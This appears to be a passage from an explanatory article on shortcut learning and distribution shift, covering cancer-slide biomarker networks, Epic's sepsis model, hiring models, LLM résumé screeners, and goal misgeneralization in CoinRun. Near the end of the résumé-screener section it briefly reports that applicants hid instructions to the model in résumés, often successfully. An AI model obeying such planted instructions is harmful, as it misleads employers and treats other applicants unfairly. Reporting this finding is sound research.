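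In a harder test, the researchers trained networks on endometrial cancers from one collection to predict mutations in TP53, a gene that normally suppresses tumours. They then applied the networks to a second collection, in which the mutation had a different relation to tumour grade. The two networks below used features from TITAN, a large model trained on 330,000 slides paired with pathology reports.

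| AUC for TP53 mutations | First collection, all cases | First collection, high grade | Second collection, all cases | Second collection, high grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network predicting one biomarker | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Network predicting several at once | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.60 |

An older type of network did even worse. Its AUC on high-grade cases fell from 0.70 in the first collection to 0.36 in the second, where it ranked tumours without the mutation above tumours with it more often than not.

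Dawood and colleagues attribute this decline to the changed relation between grade and mutation, but that is unlikely to explain all of it. If all the tumours in a subgroup have the same grade, a network that detected only grade would have an AUC near 0.5 there, not 0.36. High-grade tumours may still differ in how abnormal they look, and the collections could differ in other mutations, staining or scanners. The figure could also be unreliable if there were few cases. Another possible explanation, from *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, is that laboratories determine biomarkers in different ways, so an apparent error by a network may be a disagreement between two laboratory tests.

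A network may also score lower within a subgroup because the comparison removes legitimate evidence along with the shortcut. If a mutation makes tumours more aggressive, a high grade is partly an effect of the mutation, and comparing only tumours of the same grade discards that evidence. The subgroup scores still show how little the networks can predict about a mutation beyond what grade already indicates. Relying on grade is a mistake if the relation between grade and mutation does not hold where doctors use the network, and it did not hold in the endometrial data.

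The study also compared the networks with predictions from grade alone. The University of Warwick, where Dawood did the work, reports in *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology* that on some tasks the networks scored just over 80 percent, compared with about 75 percent for grade alone. Pathologists already record the grade, so the networks added only about five percentage points on those tasks. The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026) also reports that simple models based only on grade sometimes performed nearly as well as the networks.

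One reviewer asked whether the problem was limited to the networks tested, since other groups had reported good results from predicting many biomarkers at once. In response, the researchers added the TITAN networks, which showed the same pattern. Another reviewer suspected that differences between patient populations explained the results. The researchers repeated the breast cancer analysis with only white patients, and the pattern remained. In that analysis, the AUC for the oestrogen receptor, a biomarker that guides hormone treatment, was 0.85 overall and 0.66 for tumours of the lowest grade.

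In reply to the same objection, they trained a separate network for each grade of breast cancer. Their AUC for TP53 mutations was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for a network trained on all grades together. This evidence is weaker because each separate network had fewer cases to learn from, which could have lowered its score whether or not the combined network relied on a shortcut.

A third objection was that an oncologist has little reason to accept a prediction that is right 90 percent of the time when a laboratory can test for the biomarker directly. In the replies that Nature Biomedical Engineering published, the researchers largely agreed. They saw the networks as useful for deciding whom to test first, for research, and for cases with too little tissue for further tests.

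### Slide models that held up elsewhere

*Next-Generation Biomarkers and Artificial Intelligence in Colorectal Cancer*, a 2026 review, judges the same technology more favourably, describing the prediction of both MSI and BRAF mutations from slides as clinical-grade. It cites a meta-analysis of 30 studies in which networks detected 90 percent of MSI-high tumours and correctly ruled out 86 percent of the others. *Generalizable biomarker prediction from cancer pathology slides with self-supervised deep learning* notes that European regulators approved a first product for this purpose, Owkin's MSIntuit CRC, in 2022.

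Some of these results come from hospitals whose data were not used in training. *Role of AI and digital pathology for colorectal immuno-oncology* describes an MSI network with an AUC of 0.96 in external validations on 771 and 805 patients. The likely reasons it lists for good performance include training data from several large and varied groups of patients, and equal numbers of patients with and without MSI.

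These figures are consistent with Dawood's. An AUC of 0.96 across all patients is strong evidence that the network will sort new patients well if they resemble the validation patients. It does not show whether the network can separate MSI from the BRAF mutation, because an overall score mixes patients who have both with patients who have only one. The disagreement is sharper for BRAF, since a network that detected only MSI could still score fairly well on the kind of test that most studies report.

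The uncertainty matters less if a laboratory test follows the prediction than if doctors act on the prediction directly. Suppose that 150 of 1,000 tumours are MSI-high and a network performs as in the meta-analysis. It flags 135 of the MSI-high tumours and 119 others. A laboratory then has to test 254 tumours instead of 1,000, but 15 MSI-high patients are missed among the 746 it does not test. Confusion with BRAF does little harm here, because the laboratory test checks every flagged case. The main danger is that the network will miss more than 15 at some hospital. If doctors chose drugs directly from the prediction, nearly half of the flagged patients would get treatment for a condition they don't have.

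### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018 Epic, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a model that calculates patients' risk of sepsis from their records, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. From 2021 onwards, several external validations found that it predicted poorly. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, so in one setting the model did worse than guessing, which gives an AUC of 0.5.

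Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, name three likely causes. Only the first, the model's use of antibiotics as a predictor, is clearly a spurious feature. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order is a consequence of the diagnosis, like the chest drain. Including it raises the model's score on old records but produces alerts for infections that doctors already suspect.

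The second cause was that the sepsis labels did not follow clinical criteria. A model can be accurate for one definition and inaccurate for another without using a shortcut. The third was limited generalizability, which may reflect shortcuts but also ordinary differences between hospitals and their patients. Nobody has measured how much each cause contributed.

In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which used a set of decision trees instead of the original fixed-weight sum. According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, the new model uses the Sepsis-3 clinical definition as its target and is trained on local data. Because of this local training, a hospital no longer has to assume that relations found elsewhere hold for its own patients.

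Wong and colleagues tested both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four American health systems, using scores the models produced in real time. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and the old version's from 0.65 to 0.84. Part of the improvement may come from the definition of sepsis, because the researchers judged both versions by Sepsis-3, which only the new version was trained on.

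The researchers also checked whether the alerts only came after a doctor already suspected sepsis. They counted only predictions made before anyone had ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, all of which suggest such a suspicion. The new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90, while the original did not hold up as well. This is good evidence that the new model depends less on doctors' suspicions, even though its inputs still include the medication a patient has received.

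Performance continued to vary between hospitals. The AUC was lowest at the two academic centres that treat the most complicated cases, where more patients develop sepsis late in their stay. Such cases are harder to predict, so the variation may not involve a spurious feature. One hospital had to set the alarm at a score of 14 out of 100 to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases, and another had to set it at 37. A hospital that used another's threshold could miss many patients or be overwhelmed by alerts.

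False alarms remained common everywhere. At the threshold that caught 60 percent of cases, 13 to 26 percent of flagged patients had sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version. Staff would have to check 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within the next 12 hours. The results leave out patients without a blood count who developed sepsis in their first hour, because the model is unreliable for them. At the University of Michigan, these patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases.

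Under the Sepsis-3 definition, as the study applied it, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert could therefore look correct because it had prompted those orders. The rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the new model arrived, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

The study did not measure whether the new model reduces deaths. All four health systems had adjusted the model to their own patients, so the study does not show how well it works without that adjustment. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version. More than 100 health care organizations were still using the old one.

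## Hiring: predictors of past success and what changes them

A company never learns how well the applicants it turned down would have done the job, whereas a hospital eventually learns whether most of its patients had sepsis, including those a model failed to flag. Hiring records also tend to show what earlier recruiters and managers decided, which may not match who worked well. Unlike patients, who seldom have a reason to change their X-rays, applicants change what they submit once they find out what employers reward.

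### Outcomes only for people who got through

Researchers use the term "selective labels" for data in which outcomes exist only for cases that an earlier decision let through. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2020), in *Hiring as Exploration*, studied a Fortune 500 company that received 88,666 applications for jobs in fields such as consulting and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. About one in ten of the 4,892 applicants its recruiters interviewed was hired, and nobody knows how the other 83,774 applicants would have done in an interview.

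A model fitted to the interviewed applicants estimates

P(hired | features, interviewed)

but a company that wants to use the model on every new applicant needs

P(would be hired if interviewed | features)

The hiring rate among interviewed applicants should match the rate among all applicants with the same recorded features if recruiters chose whom to interview using only those features. Li and colleagues give an example where they did not. Suppose recruiters interview five of 50 theatre majors, choosing those who are better in ways the data do not show. Three of the five get jobs, but only two of the other 45 would have if interviewed. A model trained on the interviewed applicants puts a theatre major's chance at 60 percent, but the true figure is 5 in 50, or 10 percent.

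The error arose because the data included only applicants who were interviewed. Hospital records can cause the same kind of error when they cover only admitted patients. A held-out test would not expose the hiring model's error, because the held-out cases are also interviewed applicants.

### Past decisions as the target

A company can avoid this gap by predicting whether a recruiter granted an interview, which it knows for every applicant. Another common method is to predict hiring but count every applicant without an interview as a failure. Li and colleagues rejected both methods because neither separates a recruiter's decision from the quality of that decision. They instead predicted whether an interviewed applicant would receive and accept an offer. They acknowledge that this outcome still depends on the judgment of managers, who may be biased.

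Some early cases show what models can pick up from such data. In 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned a résumé-screening model that showed bias against women. The model penalized résumés containing the word "women", as in "captain of women's crew team". Li and colleagues also mention an audit that found another résumé model most favoured the name Jared and having played lacrosse in high school.

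Bavarian Broadcasting, a German public broadcaster, tested software that rates applicants' personalities and found that a bookshelf or glasses changed the scores. The test doesn't show why. If the software learned from people's first impressions, it may have predicted them correctly, since people may well think someone in front of a bookshelf looks conscientious.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on what the model is for. If a company's recruiters have always favoured lacrosse players, lacrosse may be a stable predictor of who gets hired there. But it is spurious if the company wants to find people who will do the job well. The model would score well on held-out data either way, because the test also counts the recruiters' decisions as correct.

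### Why a cover letter can predict good work

Even a feature that predicts good work can stop predicting it when applicants respond to it. The earlier example of a lender who rewards Oxford shoes was hypothetical, but something similar happened to cover letters on Freelancer.com, an online marketplace for short jobs such as building a website.

*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) examined about 61,000 coding jobs posted on a freelancing platform between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs drew 2.7 million applications, in which workers named a price and wrote a short proposal that served as a cover letter. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, roughly halfway through this period. In April 2023, the platform gave some paying members a button that wrote a proposal from the job description and the worker's profile. Employers could not see who had used it.

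The researchers had a language model grade how well each proposal fitted the job, using nine questions, such as whether the worker had read the details of the job post. Questions about tailoring counted twice as much as questions about general quality, such as correct English. A proposal almost entirely copied from another by the same worker got no credit for tailoring. Scores ranged from 0 to 18. The researchers measured effort as the time between a worker's first click on the job post and the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half.

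Before ChatGPT, employers valued tailored proposals. On jobs with budgets between $30 and $250, three extra points for tailoring improved a worker's chances of being hired about as much as cutting the price by $26. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because among 8,185 workers who got the job, those who scored three points higher were about 5 percentage points more likely to finish it with a five-star rating.

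Much of this link ran through effort. When Galdin and Silbert took effort and other differences between applications into account, effort strongly predicted a five-star rating, and adding it to the analysis weakened the link between proposal and rating by 41 percent. The structure is a common cause:

tailored letter ← effort → successful work

Employers could see the letter but not the effort. The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how such a signal can work. Suppose a tailored letter raises the chance of getting a job by Δp, the job is worth V to the worker, and writing the letter costs c in time and trouble. The letter is worth writing if Δp × V is greater than c. If writing is easier for able workers, there can be jobs for which

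c(able) < Δp × V < c(less able)

and then only able workers write one. With a Δp of 2 percentage points and a V of $100, the letter is worth $2, so able workers will write it if it costs them $1, and others will not if it costs them $3. When a program writes the letter for nothing, both costs drop to about zero and everyone sends one. An employer who picks a tailored letter is then no more likely to get an able worker than one who picks at random. Real letters were a noisier signal than this, but the mechanism in Galdin and Silbert's model is the same.

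### What happened when AI wrote the letters

Proposals from the platform's AI tool scored 11.9 points on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Employers had once been most eager to hire applicants with scores that high. But among 1,659 workers hired from late March 2024 onwards, the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. The estimated link was almost exactly zero, and the top of its margin of error was less than a third of the earlier estimate.

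Effort still predicted good work almost as well as before. But among proposals written with the AI tool, those that took longer had lower scores, so employers had lost their way of inferring effort.

Selective labels affect this comparison because the platform records ratings only for workers who got the job. An employer who hires someone despite a weak letter may have seen another strength, which makes letters look less informative than they are. Galdin and Silbert therefore think the true link before ChatGPT was probably stronger than their estimate. This bias should shrink when employers pay less attention to letters, so it is unlikely to explain why the link disappeared.

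Employers started paying less attention to the letters. Before ChatGPT, three extra points on a letter's score raised the chance of being hired by 30 to 40 percent among applications employers had probably looked at. That increase began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10 percent after the platform introduced its own tool. The letters' scores varied more than before, but the variation no longer helped employers tell who would do good work.

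A screening model fitted to records from 2021 and 2022 would presumably have learned to score tailored letters highly, and a held-out test on those years would have supported doing so. The later change would be concept shift, because the same letter then implied a different chance of success. Employers began to adjust within months, but a fitted model keeps its weights until somebody retrains it.

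### The simulated market without letters

The records do not show whether employers ended up with less able workers, partly because AI may also have changed how people do the jobs and which jobs employers post. To isolate the effect of the letters, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market from pre-ChatGPT data. They then simulated it without letters, so that employers could judge workers only by price and a few visible characteristics, such as reputation and country.

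In the simulation, employers hire workers from the top fifth of ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often, mainly because able workers tend to ask for more money. Without letters, they have no good way to show they are worth it, because visible characteristics account for only about 3 percent of the variation in ability. Average wages fall by 5 percent. Employers are slightly better off overall because the lower wages more than make up for the weaker workers.

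These figures describe a simulated extreme case, not what happened on Freelancer.com. The simulation makes letters worthless to employers, but in 2024 employers still gave them some weight. Before ChatGPT, a one-standard-deviation difference, or three extra points, was worth a $26 price cut. In 2024, a one-standard-deviation difference was worth about $15. The researchers also had to infer each worker's ability from their price and effort, because nobody had measured it directly.

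### A second study of the same platform

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2026) studied 5.8 million applications to Freelancer.com jobs in web programming and internet marketing between January and September 2023. It measured how well each cover letter was tailored to the job post by the overlap in their wording, giving more weight to unusual words. The main outcome was a callback, defined as the employer starting a private chat with the applicant.

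After the platform introduced its AI tool, the link between cover letter tailoring and callbacks weakened by 52 percent. Before that, a letter one standard deviation more tailored was associated with a callback rate about half a percentage point higher. Afterwards, the difference was about a quarter of a point. The average callback rate was around 7 percent. The link between tailoring and job offers disappeared.

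Workers had used the tool for only about 17 percent of all letters, but employers also discounted tailoring in the rest. The link between tailoring and callbacks fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool and by 36 percent for the others. Workers who still tailored their letters by hand therefore benefited less from doing so. Employers who had hired on the platform shortly before the tool arrived discounted tailoring by 51 percent, compared with 28 percent for those who had not.

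Employers relied more on reputation instead, and its link with callbacks grew by 22 percent. Past reviews are harder to fake than a letter, but newcomers have none. Cui and colleagues point out that the shift may favour established workers.

Cui and colleagues found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, or in wages. This does not necessarily conflict with the simulation, because they did not measure whether the people hired were more or less able. They also looked at only the first few months, when letters had lost some but not all of their value. Their "before" period started after ChatGPT's release, so they may have missed an earlier part of the decline.

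Even before the tool, tailoring explained less than 0.03 percent of the variation in callbacks beyond what the other factors explained. A feature can thus have a reliable average effect on hiring and still be of little use for predicting any one applicant's outcome. The study measures only how employers reacted to letters. The evidence that letters stopped predicting good work comes from Galdin and Silbert.

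Outside the platform, the evidence is more mixed. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports two field experiments in which language models improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but did not lead to more interview invitations. The improvements were mostly in standardized parts of the letter that had little influence on recruiters. The paper also found that recruiters who knew applicants were using language models placed more value on good letters written by people.

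*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright, 2026) uses a theoretical model to show that applicants' access to AI can increase or reduce an evaluator's mistakes. For example, it might reduce mistakes by helping good programmers who write badly, if employers had been rejecting them for their writing.

In the Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers could hire someone for the first 10 percent of a job and see how it goes. The trial measures the work itself instead of something correlated with it. Employers could also see results from people they would otherwise have turned down.

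### Fitted models compared with recruiters

Li and colleagues applied a similar idea to interviews. They compared the company's recruiters with two models, both of which started from interviews in 2016 and 2017 and selected applicants from 2018 and 2019. One was an ordinary fitted model that picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other, an exploring model, added a bonus for applicants it knew little about:

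score = predicted chance + 1.96 × B

B = √((x − x̄)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄))

Here x is the applicant's list of features, x̄ is the average list, and V reflects how much the features vary and how many cases the training data contain. The bonus B is large for people who differ from the average in ways that are rare in the data. Suppose the only feature is whether someone majored in theatre. If 10 of 1,000 past interviewees did, the next theatre major gets a bonus of about 0.62. After the company has interviewed 90 more theatre majors, the bonus falls to about 0.19.

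| Who selects | Share of selected applicants hired | Share of selected applicants who are Black or Hispanic |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Fitted model | 32% | 4.2% |
| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

This is strong evidence that curve fitting can beat people at a real task, even though the model's AUC was only 0.64 at the start. The recruiters had a hard job, with about 200 applications for each opening. Li and colleagues cite another study in which recruiters spent a median of 31 seconds on a résumé, and a 2001 review which concluded that expert judgment almost never beats a mechanical rule.

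The 32 and 27 percent figures are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the people the models picked. The researchers based them on interviewed applicants with similar features. If recruiters interviewed 1 in 20 applicants of some type, each one interviewed counted as 20. This works only if the recruiters had not spotted something relevant that was missing from the data.

Two facts support that assumption. The recruiters never met the applicants and saw mostly the same information as the models. The company also assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters could recognize hidden talent, the few applicants strict recruiters let through should have done better in interviews than those lenient recruiters let through, but they did not.

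A further check compared borderline applicants, whose chance of an interview depended on which recruiter they happened to get. Applicants the exploring model scored highly were more likely to be hired than those it gave low scores. This comparison does not assume that recruiters saw only the information the model had.

A more serious limitation is that the study defined success as being hired. The researchers trained the models to predict whom this company would hire and evaluated them by whom it did hire. They had performance ratings and promotion data for only a small number of employees. Among those employees, the models' scores correlated more strongly with good performance than the recruiters' preferences did, but the researchers call this evidence noisy.

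The conditions also suited a fitted model. Its data came from the same company, the same kinds of jobs and the years just before, and the researchers updated the model after every 100 applicants, so any shortcuts it used would probably still have worked. Black and Hispanic applicants made up 13 percent of applications but less than 5 percent of hires, a drop the model may have learned from the company's past choices.

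Learning about unfamiliar applicants lowered the exploring model's success rate by five percentage points. Li and colleagues expect this tradeoff to be worthwhile when data are scarce or when the relation between features and quality changes. In a simulation where applicants' quality changed over time, the fitted model adapted more slowly than the exploring one.

A fitted model updates its estimates only with data from applicants it selects, so it gets little data to correct its errors about groups it rarely selects. Suppose graduates of one college suddenly become much better than earlier ones. If the fitted model selects one of them a month and the exploring model selects fifteen, the exploring model gets as much data about them in one month as the fitted model gets in fifteen.

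Exploration does not help with every change, though. The bonus depends on how many similar people are in the data, not on how long ago the company interviewed them. If tailored letters had been common among past interviewees, applicants who sent them after ChatGPT came out would have received little bonus. The model could have learned about the change only from the disappointing results of the people it picked.

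### Language models as résumé screeners

A large language model can screen applicants without training on the employer's records. The employer gives it a job description and one or more résumés and asks for a score or a choice. Three audits from 2026 tested such screeners mostly on invented applicants. The researchers decided in advance who was better qualified, which avoids the problem of selective labels, but the audits cannot show who would have done the job well.

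In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on pairs of résumés in which one applicant had all of the other's relevant qualifications plus one, two or three more. The models could choose either applicant or decline to choose. Claude wrote one set of résumés and Gemini wrote another, and the ranges below give the results for the two sets.

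| Model | Picked the better applicant, one qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

The other three were Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. For eight of the nine models, at least 84 percent of errors were refusals to choose, while most of Llama 3.1 8B's errors were choices of the weaker applicant. A refusal does less harm than a wrong choice if a person then looks at both résumés, but some systems don't allow the model to decline.

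The models were supposed to decline to choose between equally qualified applicants, but most still picked one more than 10 percent of the time when the résumés contained hints of race or gender. When forced to choose, the models picked white men least often, although GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups. Accuracy fell by about 9 percentage points on average when Castleman and colleagues used real résumés for software jobs that people had posted online, so the figures in the table are probably optimistic.

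The wording and layout of a résumé can affect how a language model screens it, even when the qualifications stay the same. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented 102 applicants for 17 occupations and produced five versions of each résumé: the original, a wordier version, one in paragraphs instead of bullet points, one with AI-polished prose, and one with the kind of scrambled layout that document conversion produces. A program checked that the facts had not changed.

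Each of the six models scored the résumés one at a time, and the applicant with the higher score in each pair won. The researchers then replaced the original résumés with another version and checked whether the result changed. It changed in 28.5 percent of comparisons for Llama-3.2-3B and 45.6 percent for Gemma-2-2B, with Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Phi-3.5-mini and Mistral-7B between those figures. The most accurate model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored the better applicant higher 78 percent of the time, and its results changed in 29.6 percent of comparisons.

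Some of the changed decisions corrected an earlier error, and the count also includes cases where a tie became a preference or a preference became a tie. Simple keyword matching was stable but inaccurate. It changed only 4 to 5 percent of its decisions, but it gave the better applicant the higher score less than half the time. All six language models had at most about 8 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to the much larger models that companies can now use.

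Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, tested larger and more recent models: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They used 210 résumés for 14 jobs in India and varied the qualifications and how they asked for a decision.

All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra picked it less than half the time when it came first. When comparing four résumés, the models picked the strongest most often when it came last. The order of the résumés has no bearing on who is qualified, but it may not be a spurious feature, since nobody has shown that it predicted the right answer in training.

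The models also missed the absence of required qualifications. When Roy and colleagues had them check the résumés against a list, all four reliably detected qualifications that the researchers had added. But when required ones were removed, MiniMax-M3 detected this only 26 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best of the four, 87 percent. For a software job, removing three required qualifications lowered MiniMax-M3's average score from 72 to 59.5 out of 100, but the model still shortlisted the applicant every time it had to give a yes-or-no answer. A recruiter who reviews the shortlist might catch such an error, though recruiters can also follow faulty AI advice.

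Scores from 0 to 100 responded best to changes in qualifications, but the same score meant different things for different models. The cutoff that best matched a model's own yes-or-no decisions ranged from 53 for MiniMax-M3 to 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer who switched models and kept the old cutoff could get a very different shortlist from the same applicants.

Applicants can adapt to these screeners too, by hiding instructions to the model in their résumés. Roy and colleagues found that this often worked unless the system clearly separated the résumé's text from the employer's instructions.

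## What can be known before a model is used

Someone about to deploy a model usually has its training data, its held-out score and the model itself. They can find out much of what features the model relies on by running experiments on it, but they cannot determine from the training data alone whether those features will keep their relation to the answer.

### Two worlds with the same data

Take the image collection in which every camel stands on sand and every cow on grass. Two different worlds could have produced it. In the first, the labels record the animal, and in the second they record the landscape. The argument then runs as follows:

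1. Both worlds produce any given training set with the same probability, because animal and landscape have always gone together.
2. The worlds differ in the right label for a camel on grass, which the data do not contain.
3. The verdict of a test that uses only these data depends on nothing else.

It follows that the test gives each verdict equally often in both worlds. If T is the feature it picks as the stable one, then

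P(T = animal | first world) = P(T = animal | second world)

A test that picks the animal 90 percent of the time when the animal is the right answer also picks it 90 percent of the time when it is the wrong answer. The test therefore errs 10 percent of the time in the first case and 90 percent in the second. These two error rates always add up to 100 percent, as they would for a coin toss. Held-out images do not help, because they come from the same source as the training images.

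The argument also applies to imperfect correlations. In Li's two-feature model, training data would show how often each feature is right, but not which feature's accuracy will change later.

People avoid the conclusion by using information from outside the data. Anyone who knows that camels can walk onto grass knows something the photographs don't show. Records of which hospital each case came from also help, but only with differences between those hospitals.

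D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, give an example from epidemiology that is simple enough to work out. Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so infections grow at a daily rate of about

β − 1/D

where β measures how fast the disease spreads and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the rate is 0.2, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. Early case counts fit both pairs about equally well. But in the standard model the first epidemic peaks with 30 percent of the population infected at once, and the second with less than 5 percent. Epidemiologists deal with this by bringing in outside evidence, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

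### The coin at the end of the level

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) created the same ambiguity in a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a network so that its actions earn more reward. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. In every training level the coin was at the far right, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward.

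When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still handled the obstacles well but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization because the agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but its apparent goal was wrong.

A score alone could hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels did not seek out the coin but still got it in 59 percent of levels with random coin positions, which looks like partial success. A baseline agent got it in 55.5 percent. The paper suggests that the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

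Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the problem by placing the coin randomly in 2 percent of the training levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), spreading the coins over the last 20 percent of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. There is no general threshold for how much variation is enough, though. In a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese near the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area during training. This method also requires developers to know which correlation to break.

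Another maze experiment shows that the right answer can depend on what the designer wanted. Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of the trials they counted, although colour had been no more correct a guide than shape during training.

### Models with equal scores

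The CoinRun agents behaved the same way in repeated training runs, but in other tasks the rule a model learns varies from run to run. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that score about equally well on held-out data, and they show that such models can behave very differently on other kinds of data.

"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of an image network trained on ImageNet with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the chance elements of training. Everything else about the training was the same. On the standard test the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images they averaged 19.7 percent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's standard score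 did not reliably predict its score on the pixelated images.

Pixelation makes images harder to recognize in general, so this example is weak evidence about shortcuts. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) tested a shortcut directly in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*. They trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A common shortcut in this task is to answer yes when the two sentences share most of their words. This gives the wrong answer for "the doctor visited the lawyer" and "the lawyer visited the doctor". All 100 copies scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent on the standard test, but their accuracy on sentence pairs of this kind ranged from 0 to 66.2 percent.

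A stress test result therefore applies to only one trained model. If a company retrains the model, even on the same data, it has to repeat the test. Comparing several trained copies is an easy way to find behaviour that the data don't determine, but agreement between them is weak evidence of safety. In Li's example, the shortcut is the most accurate rule available, so every copy would learn it.

### Accuracy on the line

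Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, present a more encouraging picture. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to large neural networks, and tested them both in-distribution and on data from elsewhere. The two scores were closely related:

Φ⁻¹(accuracy elsewhere) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(in-distribution accuracy) + b

Here Φ⁻¹ is a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, and a and b depend on the pair of data sets. The line accounted for 99.5 percent of the variation for 1,060 models trained on a collection of small images and tested on a newly gathered version of it. It accounted for 98.4 percent for 162 models trained on satellite images and tested on later years. The models often lost accuracy on the new data, but their ranking stayed largely the same. The model with the best held-out score would therefore have been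 a good choice for use elsewhere.

This is compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' findings, because Miller and colleagues compared models whose scores differed widely, while D'Amour and colleagues' 50 image networks had almost identical scores. A line can describe the broad trend well and still be useless for choosing between models whose scores differ by a tenth of a point.

Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95 percent accuracy in-distribution had accuracies at a new hospital ranging from about 50 percent, no better than guessing, to 95 percent.

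Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* that the usual pattern reflects how researchers built the benchmarks. Li's model shows why this is plausible. If the spurious correlation weakens only slightly, the shortcut still beats the stable rule, so the model with the higher held-out score also does better elsewhere. Only a larger shift reverses the order. A benchmark with only the milder shift would make relying on the shortcut look harmless or even helpful.

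Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues call such a benchmark misspecified for testing robustness to spurious correlations. They derive conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on these correlations, and show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold. Most of the leading data sets they checked still show accuracy on the line. They recommend looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that change a correlation sharply. The first wave of H1N1 sharply changed a correlation that Google Flu Trends relied on.

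This argument concerns what a benchmark can test and does not establish how often harmful shifts occur. Several of the benchmarks use real changes in place or time. If the best model in one setting is usually the best in the next, that is useful to know, even if the benchmark is a poor test of methods for removing shortcuts.

### Looking inside the average

A good average can also hide a large group of cases on which the better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method called OODSelect to search for such groups. It works in five steps:

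1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and measure each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Run them all on labelled cases from a new setting, and record in a table which model got which case right.
3. Fix the size of the subset to look for.
4. Search for a subset of that size on which in-distribution accuracy and accuracy in the new setting have the lowest possible correlation across models. The program gives each case a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights step by step, with a penalty if their total strays from the chosen size.
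5. Check the correlation on other models that played no part in the search.

For chest X-rays, the researchers trained 1,800 models on four collections and applied them to a fifth. The correlation between the two accuracies was 0.86 across all the new X-rays, but −0.60 in a subset of 55,000. The table gives the largest subset they found in each data set with a correlation of about −0.3 or lower.

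| New setting | Cases | Largest subset with a reversed relation |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments about other groups | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides from one new hospital | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
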